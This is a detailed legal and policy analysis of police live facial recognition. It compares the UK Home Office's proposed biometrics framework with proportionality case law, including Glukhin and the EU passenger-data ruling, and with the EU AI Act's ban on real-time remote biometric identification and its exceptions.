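The Home Office published its plans for a law on law enforcement use of biometrics on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that drew 1,261 online responses and 588 by email, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The government intends to put the law in its Police Reform Bill. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and obligations for users of the technology, and a single oversight body to take over the work of existing regulators. The law would also require independent tests of the software for bias by age, sex and race.

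Several organisations had sent the government proposals. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a law modelled on the EU's AI Act that lists the permitted purposes. At present a superintendent or more senior officer approves a deployment, but Liberty wants an independent authority to approve every live one. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls for an extremely high threshold and broad prohibitions. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform organisation, wants rules that cover any tool any public body uses to identify or profile people for law enforcement.

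| Question | What the government was asked for | What the Home Office proposed |
|---|---|---|
| When may police scan? | Only when "strictly necessary and proportionate" (twelve groups, in Computer Weekly) | When use is "intelligence led and proportionate" |
| Who approves a deployment? | An independent authority, every time (Liberty) | No independent approval in the announcement |
| Who checks afterwards? | A regulator with powers of audit, inspection and compliance (Webster) | One body that monitors compliance and can seek an injunction |
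| Who is covered? | All public bodies engaged in law enforcement (JUSTICE) | Police and other public bodies, with a separate code for businesses |

The government has come closest to its critics on oversight and on which bodies the law covers. They are furthest apart on independent approval of deployments. An independent authority that approves deployments could stop a bad one before anyone is scanned, whereas a regulator that seeks an injunction acts after a force has broken the rules. The Home Office expects the regulator to seek injunctions only in extreme cases.

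The effect on ordinary policing will depend mostly on what "intelligence led" means. The Home Office says police would use the cameras only when "officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". This is similar to the first safeguard that Squires proposed in *Bridges*, but weaker, because he asked for reasonable suspicion or a real probability. With 18,000 people on a list, about ten of them are on a London high street on average, so an officer could honestly believe that one might be on almost any high street in the city.

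The Met's policy already sets a stricter standard for deployments under its specific intelligence category, where a person eligible for the list must be likely to be at the location. If Parliament required this everywhere, police would have to change how they use the cameras, which the Met now sends almost entirely to crime hotspots. A law requiring only that the person "could be present" might permit nearly everything the Met does now.

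In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The government had not yet laid the bill before Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee began examining how police use new technology, including live facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026).

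Webster also asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code of practice. The government plans to develop the code in consultation with the regulator, and a code is usually easier to change than an Act. If the Act only required use to be proportionate and left watchlists and locations to the code, the police would no longer write their own limits, but ministers could loosen the limits without passing a new law. The categories of people on a watchlist, the test for choosing a location and any cap on hours determine how many people the police scan, so the case for putting these rules in the Act is strongest.

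## Proportionality: when is scanning everyone justified?

An Act of Parliament could define the watchlist categories and locations precisely and still let the police scan far too many people. Courts guard against that with the proportionality test, which Prussian judges developed in the nineteenth century to restrain the police and judges across Europe now use in some form. British courts have largely not applied it to live facial recognition. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo did not rely on it in their case against the Met, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal considered only how two deployments had affected Edward Bridges.

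### Four steps

A measure that interferes with a right must pass four tests. It must pursue a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning it can help achieve that aim. It must be necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would work about as well. And it must strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the interference with people's rights.

Police searches rarely fail the proportionality test because of their aim. Article 8 of the Convention lists public safety, the prevention of crime and the protection of other people's rights among the aims a state may pursue, and finding a fugitive or a lost child fits easily. Suitability is rarely a problem either, since a camera that finds a wanted person only occasionally still helps. Most disputes are about necessity and balance, and necessity comes first. If officers could have found a man by knocking on his door, they had no need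 to scan a crowd for him, however little each scan intruded on the people in it.

The European Court of Human Rights usually combines these steps by asking whether a measure meets a "pressing social need", while EU judges assess each step separately. EU law also adds two requirements. States must respect the essence of every right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, a core they may not take away whatever the benefit, and their use of biometric data must meet a stricter test than ordinary necessity.

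### Strict necessity

Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive lets police process biometric data to identify someone "only where strictly necessary" and with safeguards. They also need one of three grounds: a law authorises the processing, it protects somebody's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. The last ground hardly fits a street scan, because a passer-by who shows her face in public has not published a biometric template of it.

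The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Ministerstvo na vatreshnite raboti* (2023), a ruling on a Bulgarian law that required police to photograph, fingerprint and take DNA from everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The judges read "only" to mean that such processing can be necessary in just a limited number of cases, and said that courts must assess the necessity with particular rigour. Police must define their purpose precisely and show that they could not achieve it as well by a less intrusive method, including one that uses no biometric data. The seriousness of the offence also matters. The judges found that a law requiring police to collect the data from every accused person, without requiring them to demonstrate all this, was in principle contrary to the directive.

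In March 2026 the same court applied this reasoning to people under suspicion. French police had arrested a climate activist over an unauthorised demonstration in Paris, and he refused to be fingerprinted or photographed, according to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*. A criminal court acquitted him of the offence behind the arrest but fined him €300 for refusing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely* (2026) reports that reasonable suspicion alone does not justify taking the data. Officers must give clear reasons each time, though these can be brief.

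The court does not always restrict the police. In November 2025 it decided a case brought by a Czech man whose convictions included misconduct in public office. According to Biometric Update's *EU police can store biometrics with no time limit*, the judges held that national law may allow police to take biometric data from suspects.

All three cases concerned people whom the police suspected or had charged. Scanning passers-by, who have done nothing to attract attention, seems harder to justify than taking a suspect's fingerprints. But the Bulgarian police wanted to keep the data for future investigations, whereas a live system deletes an unmatched template at once. The police also cannot pick out one face in a crowd without processing the others. Strict necessity therefore probably depends on whether they need to search for that person at that place and time. A force that scans the same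 high streets every week in case someone it wants to find passes by comes much closer to the systematic collection that the judges rejected.

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 also allows police to process such data only where "strictly necessary", though British courts do not have to follow the EU court's recent rulings.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow underground

On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. A police anti-extremism unit found pictures of the scene on Telegram and identified Glukhin within two days. Officers arrested him at an underground station a week after his journey. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for not notifying the authorities of his one-man demonstration.

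The police left no record of how they had identified him, and Russian law did not require one. The judges in Strasbourg accepted that the police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then, through live cameras on the underground, to find him. They relied on the speed of the identification and on the government's failure to deny using the technology. In a less suspicious case, a court might have had no basis for such a finding, which is one practical reason to require logs of every search.

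According to Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez's *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the European Court of Human Rights' first judgment on facial recognition. The seven judges unanimously found violations of the rights to private life and free expression. They strongly doubted the quality of the Russian law, which didn't limit the offences or the people for which police could use the technology, but they based their decision on necessity. They held that facial recognition needs a high level of justification, and that live use needs the highest. They found no pressing social need to use it against Glukhin, whose offence was minor and not criminal under Russian law. He had endangered nobody and blocked nobody's way, and the data revealed his political opinions.

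The judgment leaves nearly every question about fugitives open. The judges said they were deciding only about Glukhin's data, not whether facial recognition can be justified in general, and they accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, concludes that the court found the technology highly intrusive but not inconsistent with fundamental rights. Searching for a fugitive murderer would be very different from Glukhin's case. Searching for someone who missed a hearing for shoplifting falls in between, since the offence is minor but still a crime, and no political expression is involved.

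The judges also did not consider the other passengers, whose faces the cameras must have processed to find the man the police were after. They weighed only what the police did to him. By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 CCTV cameras had live facial recognition. The Strasbourg court has not yet decided whether scanning each person who walks past such a camera also requires the highest level of justification, which is the question that matters most for London or Frankfurt.

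### Checking every air passenger

The EU's Court of Justice has considered when scanning everyone is justified, in a case about airline bookings. A 2016 directive requires airlines to hand over passenger name records for everyone flying into or out of the EU. These records include itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. A special unit in each country compares them with databases and with preset criteria for suspicious travel. States may extend the scheme to flights within the EU. Belgium did so, and the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged its law.

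In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union called the EU's scheme for screening air passengers' data "continuous, untargeted and systematic" and its interference with rights serious. The court nevertheless upheld the directive behind the scheme, but interpreted it so narrowly that much of what some states had been doing was no longer allowed. The digital rights network EDRi regretted the outcome in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). In most respects, the court's limits are still far tighter than those on live facial recognition cameras in London.

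| Limit | Air passengers, after the ruling | Live cameras, under the Met's 2024 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Terrorism and serious crime | Also theft, and any offence for which a court wants someone |
| Link with the place | At least an indirect link between the offence and air travel | None required for people wanted by the courts |
| Area | All flights to and from the EU; inside it, all flights only during a real terrorist threat, otherwise selected routes | Any crime hotspot and its access routes |
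| People searched for | In databases, only people whom the authorities seek or have under alert; preset criteria may also pick out people nobody suspected before | Only people on a watchlist, including people under court orders, whose addresses police usually know |
| Matches | Staff review each one against clear written criteria | An officer compares two pictures in the street |
| Outside control | Binding review of any extension to all internal flights; prior approval of later searches, except in emergencies | A senior officer of the force approves |
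| Storage | Six months, longer only where there are grounds for concern | None for unmatched templates; up to 31 days for video |

The judges did not object to checking everyone in itself. They reasoned that if the scheme left out some passengers or some countries of origin, the people it was meant to catch could avoid it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had said much the same about number plate checks. So scanning innocent people does not by itself make police use of a camera disproportionate.

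The difference between external and internal flights matters more for scanning on the street. Because people are supposed to move freely within the EU, the judges allowed a state to check every internal flight only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat, and only for a limited period. Otherwise, it may check only routes or airports where something specific points to a need. Walking down a street is at least as ordinary as flying within the EU. By analogy, police could scan at a station where they have grounds to expect a wanted person, and at all stations for a few days after a bombing, but not on high streets in general.

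The Met could argue that a crime hotspot supplies the specific indication. That argument works for someone on the list who is suspected of robberies in that area, but not for someone who missed a hearing on the other side of London.

The ruling also counters a point that Holgate and Farbey accepted in April 2026, that adding names to a list makes the scan no more intrusive for everybody else. Airlines had already handed over the passengers' data, so using it to catch shoplifters would have required no extra collection, but the EU judges still did not allow it. They said that fighting ordinary crime can justify only interferences that are not serious. The directive covers listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the judges warned that some ordinary crimes might meet that threshold and told states to exclude them. The warning would apply in England, where theft carries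 up to seven years, so a law that defined serious crime by the maximum sentence alone would cover every shoplifter.

The high error rate did not decide the case. In 2018 and 2019, staff found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automatic check were false matches. The judges still held that the scheme was suitable because it had found some dangerous people, provided that staff properly reviewed every match. Only 0.56 per cent of the Met's alerts were false in 2025, so a claim that live recognition is too inaccurate to be suitable would probably fail.

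Live facial recognition is in some ways less intrusive than the collection of airline data, which stays on file for months and can reveal whom someone travels with and how she pays. A facial template that produces no match is deleted at once. But the judges found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact partly because it forbids the use of sensitive data, and a facial template is sensitive data. Scanning that deletes unmatched templates probably still leaves that essence intact, because the police learn nothing about the lives of the people scanned, but a citywide record of who went where might not.

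### How many scans for one find

To strike a balance, a court needs some idea of how many people the police will scan for each person they find. If cameras scan *n* faces, the wanted person has a chance *p* of being among them, and the software recognises a listed person with probability *t*, then

faces scanned per find = *n* / (*p* × *t*)

The table sets *t* at one half, roughly the value found in the Cambridge trial in Chelmsford. The first three rows use invented numbers, and the last uses the Met's log. In an average deployment, the Met scanned about 15,000 faces and found about one in 1,800 of the people on the list.

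| Search | Faces scanned | Chance that the person passes | Faces scanned per find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abducted child, good lead, one bus station | 5,000 | 1 in 5 | 50,000 |
| Abducted child, no lead, ten stations | 250,000 | 1 in 20 | 10 million |
| Murderer reported near one station this week | 25,000 | 1 in 10 | 500,000 |
| One particular person on a London list, average deployment | 15,000 | 1 in 900 | 27 million |

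Knowing where to look improves the ratio far more than better software could. Perfect recognition would halve the figures in the last column, while a good lead on where the child is cuts her figure by a factor of 200.

### The child and the murderer

If police have a lead, the search for the child passes every step of the proportionality test. The aim is to save a life, which also satisfies the vital-interests ground in Article 10. Police have a recent photograph of the child, and if they have one of the abductor, they should list him too, since software may be poor at recognising a small child. They could also trace phones, appeal to the public and post officers at exits, but none of these would work as well in the next few hours, and the necessity test does not require police to try them one by one while she gets further away. A list of two faces will produce hardly any false alerts, and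 the scan would intrude very little, and only once, on each of the 5,000 people scanned.

Without a lead, the case for scanning is less certain. Police would scan a quarter of a million people for a one in 40 chance of finding her. Someone who follows Scanlon's reasoning about the trapped technician would still run the cameras, because none of the people scanned has a complaint as serious as hers. A judge who adds up everyone's losses might hesitate. Few would condemn a single day of scanning, but the decision is harder if that day ends without finding her. If police cannot explain why a second day would be more likely to succeed, they probably no longer have a justification for scanning.

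The state's case for finding the murderer is just as clear, and murder passes any threshold of seriousness. Whether scanning is justified therefore depends on what the police know. After a credible sighting near a station, scanning there for a few days looks necessary if officers have already tried to trace him through his family, phone and bank. It may still fail, because he can read the signs announcing the scanning and stay away.

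If a fugitive could be anywhere, scanning for him fails the necessity test. The police would have no more reason to scan one street than another, and they would scan some 27 million faces for each time they found him, or more if he is careful. They could still add him to the watchlist for a deployment justified on other grounds, which is how police usually defend routine scanning, but those grounds must then be sufficient without him.

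### The missing woman and the shoplifter

Police may have no legitimate aim in searching for the woman who left home by choice. Her family's worry does not entitle the state to track down an adult who is in no danger. If she has told a friend that she means to kill herself, and the friend knows which station she was heading for, her case is nearly the same as the child's. The vital interests protected by Article 10 include those of the person whose data the police process, so the directive covers a search made to protect her.

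She also has more to lose than the other two. A search interferes slightly with everyone who walks past but deeply with her, because it aims to find someone who may not want to be found. If she fled a violent husband, an officer who stops her in front of his relatives may put her in danger. Officers often cannot tell at first which kind of case they have. But under the EU judges' reading of strict necessity, they would have to write down what suggests danger, and a fear that has faded after two days would no longer justify the search.

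Scanning the public to find a man who missed his hearing for shoplifting usually fails the necessity test. The court has his address, and it can send a letter or an officer without intruding on the public's privacy. If officers have called several times and he has moved away, a camera may be the only way left to find him. The outcome then depends on whether the public interest in finding him outweighs the interference with everyone else's privacy. Under EU law the search would fail if scanning a face counts as a serious interference, because ordinary crime cannot justify one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, says in guidelines quoted by the European Court of Human Rights that processing biometric data is a serious interference even when the police delete the template at once. English judges have called the same interference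 negligible. On their view a modest public interest would be enough to justify it, so the search might pass.

His case matters most in practice because people like him fill the lists. Of the 962 arrests that the Met's cameras led to in the year to September 2025, 549 were of people wanted by the courts. Without those 549, the same three million scans would have produced 413 arrests, or about one for every 7,300 faces rather than one for every 3,100. Some of the 549 faced grave charges, so leaving out only minor offenders would give a rate between the two. Before each deployment, a force could ask whether it would still send the van if the list held only people wanted for serious crimes or people in danger. If not, the minor cases are the real reason for the scan, and the force has to justify it on those grounds.

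### Ban it, or weigh each case?

Some critics reject this weighing altogether. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on identifying people remotely in public. The Board repeated the call in its 2023 guidelines, saying that the practice by its nature entails mass surveillance and "does not have a place in a democratic society". EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) argues that scanning the street treats everyone as guilty until proven innocent and can never be strictly necessary and proportionate. EDRi also fears that governments will use a ban with exceptions as a guide to legalising the cameras.

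Their case is strongest as an objection to weighing each search separately. The officer or judge can identify the person who would benefit, and perhaps has seen that person's family on the news. Those who lose are thousands of strangers who each lose little and do not know it. The balance therefore favours the search every time, and a hundred searches that each seemed reasonable can add up to constant scanning across a city. *Bridges* illustrates the problem, because the Court of Appeal weighed only the loss to one man.

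The best reply to the critics is that judges and legislators can weigh the whole scheme instead of one search. In the air passenger case, the EU judges counted it against the scheme that it repeatedly covered a very large part of the EU's population, and they narrowed it. The German judges did the same with number plates. Parliament could do this more directly by capping the total hours or streets scanned. Judges have also weighed an individual case, Glukhin's, and ruled against the police, but he was a named victim in court, which rather supports the critics' point about who gets noticed.

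A complete ban is also hard to defend in the child's case, because police would have to leave the bus station camera off while her abductor walked her past it. Anyone who thinks this scan can never be proportionate must believe either that an hour of scanning wrongs 5,000 people more seriously than it seems to, or that cameras bought for such emergencies will end up being used for other purposes. The second belief is far more plausible, but it is a prediction about institutions, and better control of the cameras could prove it wrong.

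Asress Gikay, who teaches law at Brunel University of London, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans and moratoria take an effective tool away from the police and prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that good rules need. He points to more than 900 arrests in a single year and recalls that campaigners once opposed CCTV too. To limit police use, he proposes a graduated proportionality test, a list of offences too minor to justify deployment, and independent authorisation for some uses.

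His argument from evidence is only partly convincing. Laboratory tests did overestimate how well the software would work on the street, so trials in real conditions have value. But the Cambridge researchers ran theirs with actors, and a ban could allow studies like that. Police have also used the technology for nearly a decade without publishing the most important evidence, which is how many of the people they arrested would soon have been found anyway.

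Police leaders emphasise missing people and public protection when they argue for live facial recognition, and European human rights law supports that argument better than arrest figures do. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father. The European Court of Human Rights held that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, though it found that the police had not breached this duty in that case. A force that had a facial recognition van, a photograph of a missing child and a good lead might well breach the duty if it didn't use the van.

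The duty supports much less scanning than the police now do. It covers the child, the suicidal woman, and the murderer if he is threatening someone in particular, but not the shoplifter. The judges in *Osman* also spoke of steps within the officers' powers, taken with respect for other people's rights, including privacy. It would be difficult to read that as obliging Parliament to create a power to scan crowds.

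## The EU ban on live identification and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU's AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, except for three kinds of search. These are allowed only if national law permits them and a court or another independent authority approves each use. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Ireland and Denmark may decide not to apply it, because the EU treaties let them opt out of some policing rules.

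### From a full ban to a compromise

The European Commission's draft of the AI Act, proposed in April 2021, already contained a ban with three exceptions. Under one of them, police could have searched for suspects in any of the 32 categories of offence covered by the European Arrest Warrant, which include swindling and forgery, if the maximum sentence was at least three years.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a much stricter text, which would have banned live identification in public places by anyone, including private companies, without exceptions. It would have let police search recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval.

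National governments wanted to keep the exceptions, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament gave up the full ban and most of its limits on recorded footage. In return, the negotiators cut the list of offences to 16 and raised the minimum to four years. The draft would have let police search for victims of any crime, including missing children. The Act allows searches for victims of only three crimes, but also for missing people of any age.

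### What the ban covers

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each part of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

The ban applies only to using a system. Article 5 does not stop a company from selling one, or a city from installing cameras capable of facial recognition anywhere it likes. The Commission gives the example of a city that installs them outside places of worship, doctors' offices and venues popular with gay people, and concludes that the installation itself is not banned. This is the weakest point of the design for anyone worried about function creep, because the city would need only a new decision to switch the cameras on. Street trials have no general exemption. A city that recruited volunteers to test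 the software at a carnival would have to follow the same rules, unless it used the Act's special schemes for testing.

"Remote" means that the system identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. People are actively involved when they deliberately step up to the camera, as they do at an e-gate or a ticket barrier that reads faces. Knowing about the camera is not enough, so the signs that British police put up would make no difference. The definition also covers recognition by voice or gait, and an officer's body camera that films a demonstration. According to the European Commission, an officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and searches a database at once may also break the ban. The case is less clear if the officer takes the picture openly, since the person knows about it but may not have agreed.

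"Real-time" covers identification without a significant delay, including "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly.

A "publicly accessible space" is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket. Shops, stadiums, trains and parks qualify, but prisons, websites and workplaces with controlled entry do not.

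The last element is the purpose, which must be law enforcement. This includes preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences and guarding against threats to public security. It also includes work that others do on behalf of the police. The ban therefore covers a shopping centre that looks for shoplifters at the request of the police, but not one that does so for itself. Shops still have to comply with general data protection law, under which the Dutch regulator warned a supermarket over its use of live recognition.

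### The three exceptions

Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

1. searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and searching for missing persons;
2. preventing a "specific, substantial and imminent threat" to people's lives or physical safety, or preventing a terrorist attack where the threat is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable";
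3. locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II of the Act, in order to investigate, prosecute or carry out a sentence, if the maximum penalty in that country is at least four years in custody.

Annex II covers murder, grievous bodily injury, rape, kidnapping, terrorism, human trafficking, the sexual exploitation of children, organised or armed robbery, and trafficking in drugs, weapons, human organs or nuclear material. It also includes environmental crime, sabotage, hijacking, crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of these offences. The third exception refers to suspects, but it also refers to carrying out a sentence, and the European Commission reads it as covering convicted offenders too.

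The list leaves out some people whom many would want found, including those sought for stalking, harassment, or sexual offences against adults other than rape and trafficking. The man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, whom the courts wanted for harassing a woman, would not have qualified. The negotiators defined the list by type of offence, which makes the rule clear but inevitably excludes some serious cases.

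In the Commission's view, police do not always need to know the identity of the person they are looking for when they are averting a threat under the second exception or investigating a crime under the third. For example, if they learn that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain place, they may scan faces there for the group's members without knowing who will carry it out, provided they have pictures of the members.

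### What police must do before and after

Police may use live recognition only if a national law allows it, even when they are looking for an abducted child. Each country decides whether to allow any of the three exceptions, and for which offences, and it may set stricter limits. A government must send its law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, but sending it does not mean that the Commission has approved it.

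Where a law exists, the force first assesses the effect on the fundamental rights of the people it is searching for, everyone else in the reference database and passers-by. It also registers the system in a non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency, it may register later.

It then needs prior authorisation for each use, on a reasoned request, from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. The authority may approve the request only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and that its duration, area and the people it targets are limited to what is strictly necessary. The European Commission adds that the area should not normally be a whole city and the period cannot be indefinite. It also thinks that reasoning similar to a Court of Justice ruling on phone data may apply here. In that case,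 the court found that a public prosecutor involved in the investigation was not independent enough to authorise access. The Met's system, in which a senior officer of the force approves each use, would not meet the EU's independence requirement on any reading.

If police cannot wait, they may start scanning and ask for authorisation without undue delay, within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results, including, in the Commission's view, a watchlist built for the search. The rule suits an abduction, in which the first hours matter most. However, a refusal comes after the police have scanned the crowd, and deletion cannot undo an arrest. But a force that misused the rule would have to explain itself to an outsider within a day, which British forces never have to do.

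Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". They must weigh the harm that might result from not using it against the consequences of its use for everyone affected. They may not arrest someone, or take any other decision that harms a person legally, based solely on the software's output. Afterwards they notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems. These authorities report each year to the Commission, which publishes totals but no sensitive operational details.

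### Can police still use a long watchlist?

The requirement that police target a specific individual is the most important condition, because it decides whether they can scan a crowd for whoever happens to turn up. The European Commission gives the example of a police van using live recognition outside a football stadium during a European Championship match. The watchlist includes people suspected of anything from serious crimes to burglary and fraud, people of interest to intelligence officers, and vulnerable people with mental health problems. Police have no information that any particular person will attend. The Commission accepts that some people on the list would qualify for an exception, but considers the list too unspecific and the deployment banned.

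It takes the same view of a festival where police scan faces at the entrances "in the hope of finding wanted criminals". The exception may apply if the police have a photograph of a man wanted for drug trafficking and reason to believe he will be there.

Use of the stadium van closely resembles ordinary practice in London. On the Commission's reading, an EU police force could not have made any of the Met's deployments at crime hotspots, which account for nearly all the Met's scanning. The Met's category for specific intelligence comes closest to what the EU permits, but the force did not use it from January to mid-October 2026.

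Police could argue for a looser reading of Article 5, which sets no maximum length for a watchlist. A force might list 500 people, all wanted for murder or rape, and maintain that it is specifically targeting each of them. The best answer is that the binding text, not just the guidelines, requires an authority to be satisfied that the area is no larger than strictly necessary. The authority can hardly judge that unless the police explain why these people might be there. A court could still accept a weaker explanation than the Commission wants, for example that wanted drug traffickers often change trains at a certain station. Until the Court of Justice rules, it will remain unclear how strong the lead must be, and for how many people at once.

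The Commission has publicly kept to its strict view. When Italy was preparing a decree on facial recognition in July 2026, a spokesperson said the EU did not want AI used to control people's daily movements in public spaces and that this was clearly banned, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026).

### The four searches under Article 5

All four answers assume that the country has passed a law using every exception the Act allows.

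- **The abducted child.** Police may search for her as a victim of abduction, and for the abductor because kidnapping is in Annex II. They may start at once and request authorisation within 24 hours, but they must fix an area and a period.
- **The convicted murderer.** Murder is in Annex II, and police may scan to carry out his sentence. They need indications of where he is, so they may not scan one city after another until he appears.
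- **The woman who left by choice.** The exception for missing persons mentions neither age nor danger, so she seems to fall within it. But the Commission stresses that adults have a right to disappear, and scanning is hardly "strictly necessary" unless something such as a suicide note suggests she is at risk.
- **The man who missed his shoplifting hearing.** Police may not scan for him. Theft is not in Annex II, so even a maximum sentence of seven years, as in England, would make no difference.

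In the third case, the search for a vulnerable missing adult is an administrative task in some countries, with no suspected crime behind it. The European Commission concludes that live recognition would then not serve law enforcement, so general data protection law would apply instead of the ban and its conditions. A frightened woman could lose the protection of prior authorisation because nobody suspects a crime, which is an odd result for a rule meant to protect people like her.

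Article 5 also rules out the Met's approach to missing person hotspots, which puts every missing person the force is looking for on one list. For each person on the list, an EU force would need a reason to look in that place.

### Searching the recording instead

The AI Act treats retrospective facial recognition as a high-risk use, which is lawful but subject to extra duties. These rules are much less strict than those for live identification.

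| | Live identification by police | Retrospective identification by police |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned unless a national law uses an exception | Allowed, with conditions |
| Offences | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any criminal offence |
| Who approves | A court or an independent authority | A court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review |
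| When | Before each use, or a request within 24 hours if urgent | Before the search, or a request within 48 hours |
| Exempt from approval | Nothing | First identification of a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the offence |

Police may not use facial recognition to search recordings in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal case, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. But the offence can be minor, so police could search last week's station footage for a shoplifter even though they may not use live facial recognition to find one.

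The difference also affects protesters. The European Commission gives the example of police comparing street footage with social media photographs to identify the organiser of a demonstration held without notifying the authorities. The AI Act does not prohibit this, but the Commission doubts that it would be strictly necessary under the Law Enforcement Directive, and cites the Strasbourg court's judgment in Nikolay Glukhin's case. Protesters' protection therefore comes from older laws, which they have to persuade a court to apply after the event. Hungary's plan to use pictures of the crowd to identify people who attended banned Pride marches raises the same difficulty.

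There are reasonable arguments for treating live and retrospective identification differently. A retrospective search usually starts from a crime that has already happened, and officers have time to check the result before they approach anyone. But these arguments weaken as more footage is stored. A search of a month's recordings from every station could reveal where a person had been each day, whereas a live camera that deletes unmatched templates could not.

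### How long is a short delay?

Which set of rules applies depends on whether a search is "real-time", but neither the Act nor the guidelines set a cutoff in minutes. According to the European Commission, a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera captured their face, so the cutoff varies by place. At a football match, where the crowd stays for two hours, a search run an hour after the gates open would still count as live. On a high street, police might wait fifteen minutes and call the same search retrospective.

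Such a delay would make the search nearly useless for arresting a fugitive, so most police forces would have little reason to exploit it. But it could be useful to a force that wanted to know where people had been rather than stop them. A judge could treat a deliberate wait as an evasion, since the definition includes short delays to prevent this. Still, a fixed minimum delay of, say, 24 hours would have been easier to enforce.

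### Whose definition of a crime?

Annex II names offences without defining them. An assault may count as grievous bodily injury in one country and as a lesser offence in another, and the maximum sentence may exceed four years in only one of them. "Sabotage" is a particular concern because a government could define it to cover activists who damage a pipeline. National law also helps determine what counts as an imminent threat to life, though the threat of a terrorist attack is a concept of EU law that courts should interpret the same way in every member state.

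Governments have limited room to widen these exceptions. Parliaments can change the definition of a listed offence and raise its maximum sentence, but they cannot add theft or an unauthorised march to the list. Every use must also be strictly necessary, so a country that stretched "sabotage" to cover a sit-in would still have to convince an independent authority that the scan was justified.

### Borders and intelligence services

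Border control points do not count as publicly accessible, so the ban does not protect travellers there. The ban covers an airport's halls and shops but not its passport desks. It also covers the street leading to a land crossing and, normally, a nearby forest. The exclusion is easier to defend for a passport check, where travellers expect officers to establish who they are, than for a camera that scans everyone in the queue for people wanted for unrelated crimes.

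The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency, but not police who borrow the agency's system to catch a robber. The Court of Justice includes terrorism in national security, but the Act also lists it among the reasons for police searches. An intelligence service following a suspected terrorist through a station with live facial recognition therefore needs no authorisation under the Act, while police following the same man do. The European Commission says that preventing threats to public security is law enforcement whenever police do it. This keeps police under the Act, but outsiders will rarely learn which service asked for the search.

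A company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the users of banned live identification are mostly police forces, and each country decides whether and to what extent its public authorities can be fined. People can also ask a national court for an injunction, but they first have to find out that the police scanned them.

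### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

In July 2026 the EU made its first substantive amendments to the AI Act, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the ban on live identification. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows the same wording as before for Article 5(1)(h), its three exceptions and all the conditions in paragraphs 2 to 7. The regulation added bans to Article 5 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. These took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

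The Omnibus nevertheless affects facial recognition by delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The start date for stand-alone systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay includes AI used in law enforcement. The Act's conditions for retrospective searches are also delayed, so until then police in the EU have to follow only the Law Enforcement Directive and national law when they search recordings. This gives forces that find the live rules too strict even more reason to use recorded footage.

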